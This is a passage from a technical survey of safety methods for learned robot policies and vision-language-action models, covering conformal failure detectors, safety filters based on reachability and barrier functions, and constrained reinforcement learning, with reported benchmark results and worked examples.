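The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this requirement in its proof for STAC. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that violate it in practice: changed surroundings, different operators, worn hardware and drifting sensors. Policies also tend to fail under these changes, so the guarantee is likely to lapse when failure detection matters most. Some safety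 filters try to adapt their thresholds during operation.

### What the detectors achieved

Two measures recur in the results. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. It does not depend on a threshold. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 means that successes tend to score higher than failures.

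FAIL-Detect learns to detect failures from successful runs alone. Xu and colleagues tried several scores and report an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on a real two-armed robot. These averages use the best score in each setting, and a developer would not know beforehand which score that is. The robot folded towels and wiped up spills, and the researchers then changed the scene, for example by giving it a green towel when the training data contained only white and grey ones. Most scores did worse in the changed scenes when their thresholds came from ordinary ones, and some flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Recalibrating in the new scene helped, but it requires successful runs there.

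Römer and colleagues' detector, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions have high entropy, with both measured over a window of recent steps. Its balanced accuracy was 78% across three simulated and two real tasks. The table compares this rule with one that needs only one of the two signals, for different kinds of threshold. Alarm times are fractions of the longest permitted run, averaged over the failures caught.

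| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Varies with time, no guarantee | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both signals | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Both signals | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 0.45 |
| Either signal | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Either signal | Varies with time, no guarantee | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

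The headline result comes from the method in the first row, which interrupted 35% of successful runs. Its threshold has no proven limit on such interruptions. The two conformal versions that require both signals still interrupted 13% to 16% of successful runs, above the set limits of 1% to 10%. The tests included successful runs in altered scenes, which the proof doesn't cover.

SAFE addresses a harder problem, because a VLA may be told to do tasks on which nobody has calibrated a detector. On unseen simulated tasks, its better version reached an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. On a real arm, with 3 of 13 tasks held out, no detector exceeded 0.64. SAFE roughly kept to the false-alarm limit on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. *SAFECAST* (2026) modifies SAFE's training and calibration to make it more reliable on unseen tasks.

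### Rejecting action chunks before execution

A detector can also score a proposed chunk before the robot moves. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier on the instruction, the camera image, the robot's joint state and the next five actions. If the estimated probability that the chunk is valid falls below a threshold, the VLA generates another chunk, up to five in total. The training labels come from a network that estimates future reward, with penalties for events such as collisions and drops. A chunk labelled valid is therefore promising for the task but not necessarily safe.

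On held-out data, the verifier passed 2% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. Sun and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated episodes in each of four sets of tasks, and average success rose from 30.79% to 37.62%. Picking at random among several candidates brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the verifier's choices. Each check took 184 milliseconds on average, and together with the extra sampling, the checks raised the average time per step from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

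The design has no safe stop, so if all five candidates fail the check, the robot executes the one with the highest predicted value. The verifier is also off for the first 20 steps of each episode. Retrying makes it more likely that an invalid candidate passes, a problem Wan and colleagues describe for statistical checkers. If all five candidates are invalid and the verifier has an independent 2% chance of accepting each one, the chance that at least one passes is 9.6%.

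### Different policies fail in different ways

A less computationally demanding approach monitors only the commands sent to the motors, not images or activations. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested which properties of these commands predict failure in three kinds of policy. VQ-BeT builds its movements from a learned set of discrete codes. Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a smooth trajectory. ACT outputs continuous movements in chunks. Gupta tested VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy on pushing a T-shaped block into position in the same simulated scenes, and ACT on passing a cube from one hand to the other with a simulated two-armed robot with 14 joints.

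The *reversal rate* is the share of steps and joints at which the command changes sign, such as from left to right. *Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes. The speed check counts commands that exceed a limit derived from demonstrations. The table gives the AUROC of each measure for predicting failure.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
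| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

Reversals predicted failure for all three policies. A policy that keeps changing direction is usually making no progress, however it generates its actions. Jerk predicted failure well only for VQ-BeT, whose output jumps when it switches from one code to another. VQ-BeT's average jerk was 2.7 times that of Diffusion Policy on the same task.

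Speed violations did not predict failure for ACT or Diffusion Policy. Without the monitor's limits, ACT failed in 19 of 50 episodes, mostly with physically ordinary movements that didn't accomplish the task. Diffusion Policy episodes with more speed violations were slightly more likely to succeed, which Gupta attributes to larger, more confident movements. He calls speed violations non-predictive for every policy, but VQ-BeT's score of 0.69 is better than chance and equals the jerk score for ACT, which he calls intermediate.

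Gupta describes speed checking as the most common safety mechanism in the code that runs VLAs. A speed limit is useful because it reduces the force of an impact, but his results show that a robot can be failing while it stays within the limit.

The samples were small, with 100 episodes for the block task and 50 for the cube, and all the tests were in simulation. ACT had a different task and robot, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the task. No measure of this kind can detect a smooth, decisive movement towards the wrong cup. Gupta also computed each measure over a complete episode, so the AUROC values describe how well he could sort episodes after they had ended.

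### Why good separation may not give a usable warning

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, show that how well a signal sorts runs by outcome can differ greatly from how well it warns of a coming failure. They covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut OpenVLA's success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of one layer to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, it separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Disagreement among actions scored 0.496, no better than chance.

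With the threshold set at the 95th percentile of the scores from runs with an unaltered image, the same classifier gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode on those runs. Some may have been justified, as OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 such episodes in the main experiment. But this threshold makes frequent alarms likely, because 5% of *steps* exceed it, or about 20 steps in an episode of 400. The conformal rule instead limits the share of *runs* with an alarm, which requires a higher threshold and leads to more missed failures.

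The 0.972 figure is also optimistic. Mahato and Ren trained and tested the classifier on runs with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. They present the result as separation after the fact rather than prediction. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

The way researchers end test runs can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In many benchmarks, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues to the time limit. Suppose successful runs end by step 16 and failures last until step 48. An alarm that always goes off at step 24, whatever the robot is doing, then classifies every run correctly. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) calibrated this kind of alarm with FIPER's own method. Its balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of five tasks, and on the block-pushing task it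 scored 0.971 against FIPER's 0.712. In 816 new episodes with another policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the alarm's score from 0.500 to 0.965.

Researchers already knew of this problem. SAFE's simulation results use each run only up to the length of the task's shortest run. Römer and colleagues proposed a measure that gives less credit for late alarms, and on that measure the clock never significantly beat FIPER. A stricter test compares only runs that are still going at the same moment. At a quarter of the longest run's length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough data, where chance is 0.5. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the detectors they audited give useful warning of the onset of failure.

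A long lead time can also be misleading, because a detector that warns often will record one even if its early warnings have nothing to do with the failure. In one of Mahato and Ren's exploratory tests with covered images, the average lead time was 182 steps, but the detector gave about ten warnings per episode.

### What the robot can do after an alarm

The simplest response is to pause. This suits an arm holding a cup over a table, but not a humanoid in mid-stride. The robot can also retry, by sampling a new action or returning to an earlier state known to be good. It can replan, for example by handing the task to a slower, more capable model. Or it can ask for help, which works only if a person is available and reacts in time. Mahato and Ren tried sending a null command, repeating the last command and ending the run, and point out that none of these diagnoses the problem or recovers the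 task.

All these responses take time. If the arm is 10 cm from the woman's hand and approaches at 0.25 m/s, it will make contact in 0.4 seconds. STAC takes 1.45 seconds per step, so it would finish too late, and a vision-language model that receives one frame per second might not receive a frame showing the hand before contact. A danger this close requires a safety filter, which can act without evidence that the task is going wrong.

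Even an early alarm achieves little if no available response works. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested what each response would have achieved by saving the complete state of simulated runs every 8 or 10 steps and restarting from the saved points. It counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. One VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, failed 66 runs in altered scenes. Only 14 of these contained a recoverable point if the policy simply carried on, but 34 did if the robot could also run a fixed script that paused, released any held object and drew the arm back. In the other 32 runs, neither response met this threshold at any saved point, so even with a perfect detector the robot would have needed some other response, such as a full reset. In some other conditions, the script made recovery less likely.

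A reset also has a downside, and a false alarm incurs it without any benefit. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail, stopping a doomed run immediately saves one minute, and stopping a good run wastes three. Perfect detection saves 10 minutes in total, which three or four false alarms among the 90 good runs would cancel out. Even a detector that catches every failure therefore saves time only if its false-alarm rate is below 3.7%. Using the savings, losses and failure rates in their own experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that this limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% for an ideal detector. A monitor tuned to the customary 5% false-alarm rate did worse than never intervening. Results favoured real monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons using conventional measures of accuracy and timing, but none of the 15 comparisons that weighed savings against losses showed a benefit over letting the robot carry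 on.

This calculation includes only time and resets. If a missed failure could scald or crush someone, a much higher rate of false alarms could be worth accepting, provided the response to the alarm prevents the injury.

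## Safety filters that are learned or work from camera images

A failure detector can work directly from camera images because it only has to estimate whether a run is going badly. A safety filter must also supply a safer action. To do this, the filters described so far need the state of the robot and its surroundings and a model of how that state changes, but a robot in a kitchen has joint readings and images instead. Exact reachability analysis can handle only about six variables, while one 256 × 256 colour image contains 196,608 numbers. There is also no known formula for when a failure such as a bag spilling begins.

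Researchers have tried to close this gap by training networks to estimate the reachability value, by computing reachability inside a learned world model, and by using vision models to turn images into simple shapes that a conventional barrier filter can use.

### Learning the reachability value

A *safety critic* is a network Q(z, a) that estimates the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it takes action a in state z and then acts as safely as possible. The state z can be measured directly or be a *latent state*, a list of numbers that another network, the *encoder*, computes from images. Training uses recorded steps from a state z to the next state z′ and moves Q(z, a) towards the target

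R = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a′ Q(z′, a′) },

where ℓ is the present margin. With γ = 1, this is the reachability recursion without disturbances. A value slightly below 1 makes the repeated updates settle on a single answer. The rest works like the switching filter: a *safety policy*, which picks the action with the highest Q, takes over whenever the task policy's action has a Q below a threshold ε.

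*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) measured the errors of such critics on a simulated car steering around one obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. A critic given the car's true position and heading wrongly rated 1.1% of all states as safe. The learned safety policy avoided a collision from 246 of the 250 starting states in which the exact controller avoids one. Learning thus replaced the formal guarantee with a measured success rate of 98.4%, even with only three variables and perfect measurements.

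### A threshold that follows the critic's errors

A critic tends to be less accurate in situations that its training data covered poorly, so no fixed threshold suits every situation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), which raises the threshold when the critic turns out to have overestimated safety.

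After each step, the new image lets the robot compute the target R for the action it has just taken. The score max{Q − R, 0} measures how far the critic overestimated safety. The filter stores these scores and takes q, the value that a share 1 − αₜ of them do not exceed. The task policy's next action passes only if

Q ≥ q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ.

The filter also adjusts αₜ at each step. It adds λ(α − 1) if the latest score exceeded q, which counts as a miss, and λα otherwise. In the experiments, the target α was 20% and the step size λ was 0.05, so a miss lowered αₜ by 0.04 and any other step raised it by 0.01. Several misses in a row make the filter much stricter, until it hands control to the safety policy regardless of the critic's estimate.

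Unlike the conformal calibration of failure alarms, the adaptive version does not require new runs to resemble earlier ones. With these settings, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps but 17 points after 100. But a miss is a disagreement between the critic and a target computed from the same critic. The bound, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft guarantee, therefore limits errors in the learned safety value but does not directly limit collisions.

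ACoFi was tested on two simulated cars that navigated by camera images. The second car, in a benchmark called CarGoal, had to avoid both fixed and movable obstacles, and its training set contained 2,000 runs. The table gives the average number of steps per run in which the learned safety value was below its limit. Runs lasted about 600 steps for the first car and 1,000 for the second.

| Test | Task policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
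|---|---|---|---|
| First car, same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| First car, random speed and steering errors | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

The first car always reached its goals. In CarGoal, either filter cut the number of goals reached per run by about four fifths, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 1.20 with ACoFi. The table also relies on the critic's estimates, so a collision the critic did not predict might hardly affect it. There were no trials on a physical robot.

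Moving a threshold also changes which states the robot visits, so data collected under the old threshold no longer represent its behaviour. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) therefore adds a second stage that verifies safety under the conditions the adjusted filter produces.

### Reachability inside a world model

A *world model* consists of an encoder and a *transition model*, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Nakamura and colleagues compute reachability on these predictions, so their method can handle hazards that people recognise easily but can't describe with geometry.

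Their robot, a Franka arm with two cameras, had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random actions, 150 in which a person lifted the bag safely and 150 in which sweets fell out. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier on the latent states to serve as the margin ℓ(z). The critic and the safety policy then learned entirely from the world model's predictions, without any further spills on the real robot.

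The classifier detects a failure only once it is visible, and the critic must estimate when it became unavoidable. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the critic's learned value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the classifier responded at step 28, after they had fallen.

The calculation in latent space is

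V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] },

where E is the average over the next states the model predicts. Classical reachability uses the worst disturbance here. Even an exact solution would therefore lack the worst-case guarantee, and it would apply only to the world as the model represents it.

In 50 simulated attempts, the filter reduced the share in which a block toppled from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a poor task policy on demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end while the opening was sealed. When the bag was open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In 3 of those 4 runs, it spilled only one sweet. With so few runs, 4 spills are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 8% and 55%. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in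 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the similarity between the bags, but the transition model had never learned how a stiff bag moves. Tests that vary only colours and backgrounds can therefore miss failures caused by unfamiliar physics.

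Adding a new safety rule normally requires training a new critic. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting a person specify the forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is in use. For example, a robot that sweeps objects across a table can be given a picture showing the objects in a place they must not go. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a latent filter to a walking humanoid's velocity commands and replaces a command when the critic's value falls below a threshold.

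### Hazards that the latent state leaves out

A latent filter can distinguish states only by the information its encoder preserves. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share a latent state, in which case the filter must treat them alike. Ambiguous measurements limit any checker in this way, but a latent filter can have this problem even when the original images differ, because the encoder may have discarded the difference. Wang and colleagues explain that this happens because a latent state may contain everything needed to predict the task reward but lack a fact needed to choose a safe action.

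Developers can use safety labels to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, but the classifier can't recover information the encoder has lost. They can also include the labels in the world model's own training, or use them to train a separate safety encoder and leave the world model unchanged.

Labels alone do not help if the camera does not capture the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies a pan of wax that may overheat on a hotplate and a bottle whose colour image does not show whether it is full of rice. It compares filters that use only colour images with filters that also use an infrared camera for the pan or a touch sensor for the bottle.

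### Predictions that turn out wrong

World models can predict a harmless outcome for an action that will cause a failure. The critic learns from these predictions, so it overestimates safety and the filter intervenes too late.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) presents UNISafe, which compares the predictions of several networks. When the predictions differ by more than a calibrated threshold, UNISafe treats the latent state as a failure, so the safety policy learns to avoid it. UNISafe does not formally guarantee zero failures.

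However, networks can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery patch in a simulated car's path, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks all made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. ACoFi also failed, as its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the patch because the critic and its target depended on the same wrong model.

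Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder obtains from the next image. The distance ‖z − ẑ‖ measures the model's error directly. The adaptive conformal rule uses recent errors to set a radius, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then searches all latent states within this radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the radius increased, and the filter steered the car away in time.

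They also tested a Franka arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The training data were 350 successful runs and 150 failed runs, in which the tomato landed outside the bin. They replayed recorded movements 480 times with four filters. Under familiar conditions, all four prevented many of the failures. When the movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, ACoFi and a filter with no correction for model error prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method prevented many.

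Excessive caution may not show up in replays, because the recorded movement continues no matter what the robot did before. In one simulation, the task policy instead reacted to each new state as an arm carried a globe past a vase. When the researchers made the world model's timing wrong or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled. The new method had the highest success rate.

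Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens in at most 56% of the steps in a ten-second run (45% plus an allowance of 11 percentage points for a run of that length). The bound is loose, and it does not limit how often tomatoes are dropped. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions may make them differ. In addition, the method can widen the radius only after an error has occurred.

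*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) accounts for the world model's errors during training by having an opponent alter its predictions to make the outcome as bad as possible, within limits calibrated on 200 held-out runs. This restores the worst-case game of classical reachability, but only for errors within those limits.

### Shapes for a barrier filter around an unchanged VLA

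Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, keep the classical barrier filter and use vision models only to supply its geometry. Their system, AEGIS, needs no retraining of the VLA. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds the named object in the image.
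3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn that part of the image into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely errors and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the remaining points. Another ellipsoid represents the robot's hand.
5. A barrier function h measures the distance between the two ellipsoids. A quadratic program then finds the velocity command closest to the VLA's that satisfies ḣ ≥ −10h.

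Hu and colleagues tested the system on 16 simulated tasks, adding obstacles either near the target object or in the arm's path. They ran 1,600 episodes with π₀.₅ as the VLA. Collisions did not end an episode, so the success rates include runs in which the robot hit something.

| Tasks and permitted hand movement | Collision-free, VLA alone | Collision-free, with AEGIS | Success, VLA alone | Success, with AEGIS |
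|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, without rotation | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| All tasks, with rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Long tasks only, with rotation | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |

On average the filter improved safety. It also improved success, because a robot that knocks over an obstacle may block its own access to the target. But it made success less likely on long tasks with rotation. Hu and colleagues observed the distribution shift that barrier filters can cause, for example when the arm rose higher above the table than it usually does in the VLA's training data.

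Hu and colleagues also prove that the robot's hand will not hit the obstacle, assuming that the vision system identifies the right object and that each ellipsoid completely encloses what it represents. The second assumption can fail because the 20% of points that the system discards may include part of the obstacle. Collisions still occurred in 31% of episodes with rotation. The researchers attribute these collisions mainly to misidentified objects, inaccurate positions and overly aggressive removal of points. The arm's other links may also hit things, since the barrier covers only the hand.

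The barrier proof therefore applies only to one hand and one obstacle, and only when its conditions hold. Whether they hold depends on the scene, and in these tests they often did not. Hu and colleagues also tried two tasks on a real Franka arm. The VLA alone hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they present these trials in a video and give no collision or success rates.

### Verdicts that arrive late

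A correct answer about an image can be out of date by the time the robot uses it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, puts monitoring with vision-language models at about once per second, far slower than a barrier filter. In AEGIS, the barrier calculation took 0.356 milliseconds, or 1.86% of a control cycle. The full cycle therefore lasted about 19 milliseconds, most of which the VLA used, so a large vision-language model could hardly have examined every new image. An ellipsoid from an earlier image is adequate for a stationary milk carton, but Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work.

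Suppose a vision-language model receives one camera image per second and needs 0.3 seconds to answer. From one image, it correctly identifies the object in the arm's path as a box, but a person reaches over the box just after the camera takes that image. The hand first appears in the next image, one second later, and the robot receives the model's answer 0.3 seconds after that. At 0.25 m/s, the arm travels 32.5 cm in those 1.3 seconds.

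A robot that keeps the distance required for a person from every object is unaffected by late answers, but on a narrow worktop it may never get past a box. A robot that relies on the latest answer can pass the box, but it keeps the same small distance throughout the gap between answers. A compromise is to widen the margin as the answer ages. Let p be the weight the robot gives to the possibility that the object is a person. After an answer of age τ, it can use

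p(τ) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) e^(−τ/T),

where p₁ is the weight just after the answer, p₀ is a cautious default and T sets how quickly the answer loses influence. The robot adds p(τ) times the extra distance it would keep from a person. With p₁ = 0.1, p₀ = 0.5, T = 1 second and an extra distance of 10 cm, the addition grows from 1 cm for a fresh answer to 3.9 cm after 1.3 seconds. The age must count from when the camera took the image. If it counts from when the answer arrives, the margin is too small for the actual delay.

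The margin in this example is still less than half of what a person would need. To guarantee the full 10 cm at every moment, the robot would have to add a fixed buffer of 9 cm, which would make it almost as restricted as one that treats every object as a person. The robot therefore needs a way to detect fast-moving hazards without first recognising them. A depth camera can show that something has entered the arm's path, and the filter can stop the arm before a slower model identifies the object. That model's result can then determine whether the robot may go around the object or must wait.

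Delayed images also affect latent filters. In one part of the tomato test, Cao and Bansal gave the world model images that were ten control steps old, a delay of about 0.67 seconds at 15 steps per second. Their method still prevented many failures, twice as many as the best of the other filters. UNISafe responded too weakly, probably because the old images still looked familiar. The extra search raised the average computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, still within the 67 milliseconds available.

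### Keeping learned predictions out of the hard limits

A learned model of danger can be useful even if no guarantee depends on it. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026), a world model predicts the progress and collision risk of 8 or 16 candidate action sequences and ranks them. A separate program with fixed rules then rejects every candidate that violates the robot's geometric or physical limits. If none remains, the robot first tries to stop safely, then tries other responses if necessary, the last of which is to request human control. A bad prediction can therefore make the robot choose a poor candidate, but not one that the rules forbid.

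In 600 simulated episodes, this combination raised success by 7 percentage points over the fixed rules alone. Its 3-point advantage over ranking without the fixed rules could be due to chance. The share of collisions that the predictions missed fell from 21% to 14%, but a filter that relied on these predictions alone would still miss that 14%.

The fixed rules need a cautious model of the robot and a reliable map of free space. Zhong and colleagues' guarantee does not cover sensor blind spots, unmodelled loads or flexible obstacles.

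## Training policies under safety constraints

Filters, shields and failure detectors guard a task policy that has already been trained. Developers can also train the policy itself to output dangerous actions less often. This reduces violations, sometimes by a large factor, but nothing in the trained network blocks the dangerous actions it still outputs. For example, the humanoid walking policy that Muraccioli and colleagues tested had safety training but still broke its limits about ten times per second on the real robot.

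### A limit on expected cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, each step earns a reward rₜ for progress on the task and incurs a cost cₜ for any safety violation. Training looks for the policy parameters θ that solve

maximise J_r(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

subject to J_c(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ b,

where b is the permitted expected cost. The usual method turns the limit into a price. It defines

L(θ, λ) = J_r(θ) − λ (J_c(θ) − b),

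where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is the amount of reward the policy loses per unit of cost. Training alternates between two updates. The first changes θ to increase L at the current price. The second changes the price to max{0, λ + α(J_c − b)}, where α is a step size. The price therefore rises while the policy exceeds its limit and falls when the policy is below it, so developers don't have to guess the right penalty in advance.

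*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to vision-language-action models. The simulated robot had to find an object in a home with several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in sequence. The training signal for safety was the number of safety rules the robot broke at each step. The rules covered getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

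The limit was 20% of the safety cost of FLaRe, a version trained only for task success. In the search task, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6 per run, which made the limit 2.32. With a step size of 0.035, a policy as unsafe as FLaRe would raise the penalty weight by 0.035 × (11.6 − 2.32) ≈ 0.32 at each update. The cost usually fell below the limit within about the first million of the 15 million training steps.

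The table gives the success rate and the average cost per run in the final tests.

| Task | Task reward only (FLaRe) | Fixed penalty for violations | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 82% / 12.4 | 75% / 4.8 | 87% / 1.9 |
| Pick up | 91% / 7.1 | 92% / 7.5 | 93% / 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 61% / 43.4 | 45% / 18.2 | 64% / 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost over the three tasks was 84% lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was slightly higher. When the researchers made the task impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.2, while FLaRe kept colliding with things and averaged 71.7. But SafeVLA still averaged eight violations per run when the robot had to find and fetch an object.

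The training scenes mattered as much as the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, its cost in the search task was 5.0 instead of 1.9. Training also enforces the cost limit only under the conditions it covers. With unfamiliar colours, lighting or materials, the average cost in the search task was between 2.5 and 3.2, above the limit of 2.32. Zhang and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot on one pick-up task, which they showed on video without reporting success or violation rates.

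Later methods reduce the safety cost further. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a learned safety critic to decide when to train the policy for reward and when to train it for recovery, and reports 57% lower cost on average than SafeVLA. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains on safety costs that a video world model predicts. Others leave the policy unchanged and choose better among its actions while the robot runs. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, did this in six settings of SafeVLA's benchmark and cut the cost by between 1.9% and 57.5%.

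### Why a low average can hide a disaster

Suppose designers assign a cost of 1 to a bumped chair and 1,000 to a crushed hand, and limit the expected cost to 2 per run. A policy that bumps two chairs in every run meets the limit, and so does one that never bumps a chair but crushes a hand once in 500 runs, because 1,000/500 = 2. A robot that does 20 runs a day would then crush a hand about every 25 days. Lowering the limit to 0.01 reduces the rate to one crushed hand in 100,000 runs, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would do that many runs in five days.

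SafeVLA's costs don't distinguish severity, so a crushed hand would count the same as a bumped chair. Zhang and colleagues chose this for simplicity and suggest weighting costs by severity in future work. In their tests, the training reduced the worst cases as well as the average, and the highest cost of any run was 1/35 of FLaRe's highest. But the constraint doesn't require the worst cases to improve, and a test of ordinary length would probably miss an accident that happens once in 100,000 runs.

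*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of failure to be zero and achieves this with a filter rather than a cost. Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS barrier filter, criticise SafeVLA for having no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot runs.

### CBF-RL: a filter during training only

*CBF-RL* tries to teach a policy what a control barrier function would otherwise enforce. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use the barrier in two ways during simulated training. A filter corrects each unsafe action before the simulator executes it, and an extra reward term penalises the policy for having proposed it:

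r_cbf = min{ ḣ(u_task) + γh, 0 } + exp(−‖u_task − u_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first part measures how far the proposed action u_task violates the barrier condition. The rest depends on how far the filter had to move the action to make it safe, and is never below −1.

For example, the robot 0.5 m from a wall may approach it at no more than 1.0 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s, the simulator executes 1.0 m/s. The first part of the extra reward is −0.5 and, with σ = 0.5, the rest is −0.63, so the penalty is 1.13 before weighting. A proposal of 1.0 m/s has no penalty. Without the extra reward, both proposals would lead to the same movement and reward, so training would not favour the safe one.

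Yang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives the success rate in 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Barrier reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

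The policy trained with the filter alone became dependent on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy trained without one. The barrier reward largely prevented this and accounts for almost all of the safety that remained when the filter was off. With the filter off, the policy trained with both the reward and the filter had a success rate of 92.7%, compared with 91.9% for the reward alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding the filter during training helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% against 87.6%). Even for the best policy, switching off the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%.

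They then trained walking policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the real robot without a filter. For obstacles, the barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a depth camera located. The robot changed speed and direction to avoid obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. For stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot could not see the stairs and relied on its joint and body sensors. It climbed steps 30 cm high, but with a policy trained without the barrier, it caught its feet on them and stumbled.

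The stairs show an advantage of this approach. The filter can work during training because the simulator provides the exact position of each riser. On the real robot, a filter would need sensors to locate the risers, but the policy handled the stairs without them. Yang and colleagues present individual runs rather than failure rates, so the tests do not show how often the policy fails.

### Keeping the same filter in training and use

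The alternative is to train the policy with a filter and never remove it. Oh and colleagues prove that, with the least restrictive filter, a policy that is optimal under the filter performs as well as the best policy that is always safe. The proof also assumes that every run starts in the safe set and that the robot's dynamics do not change.

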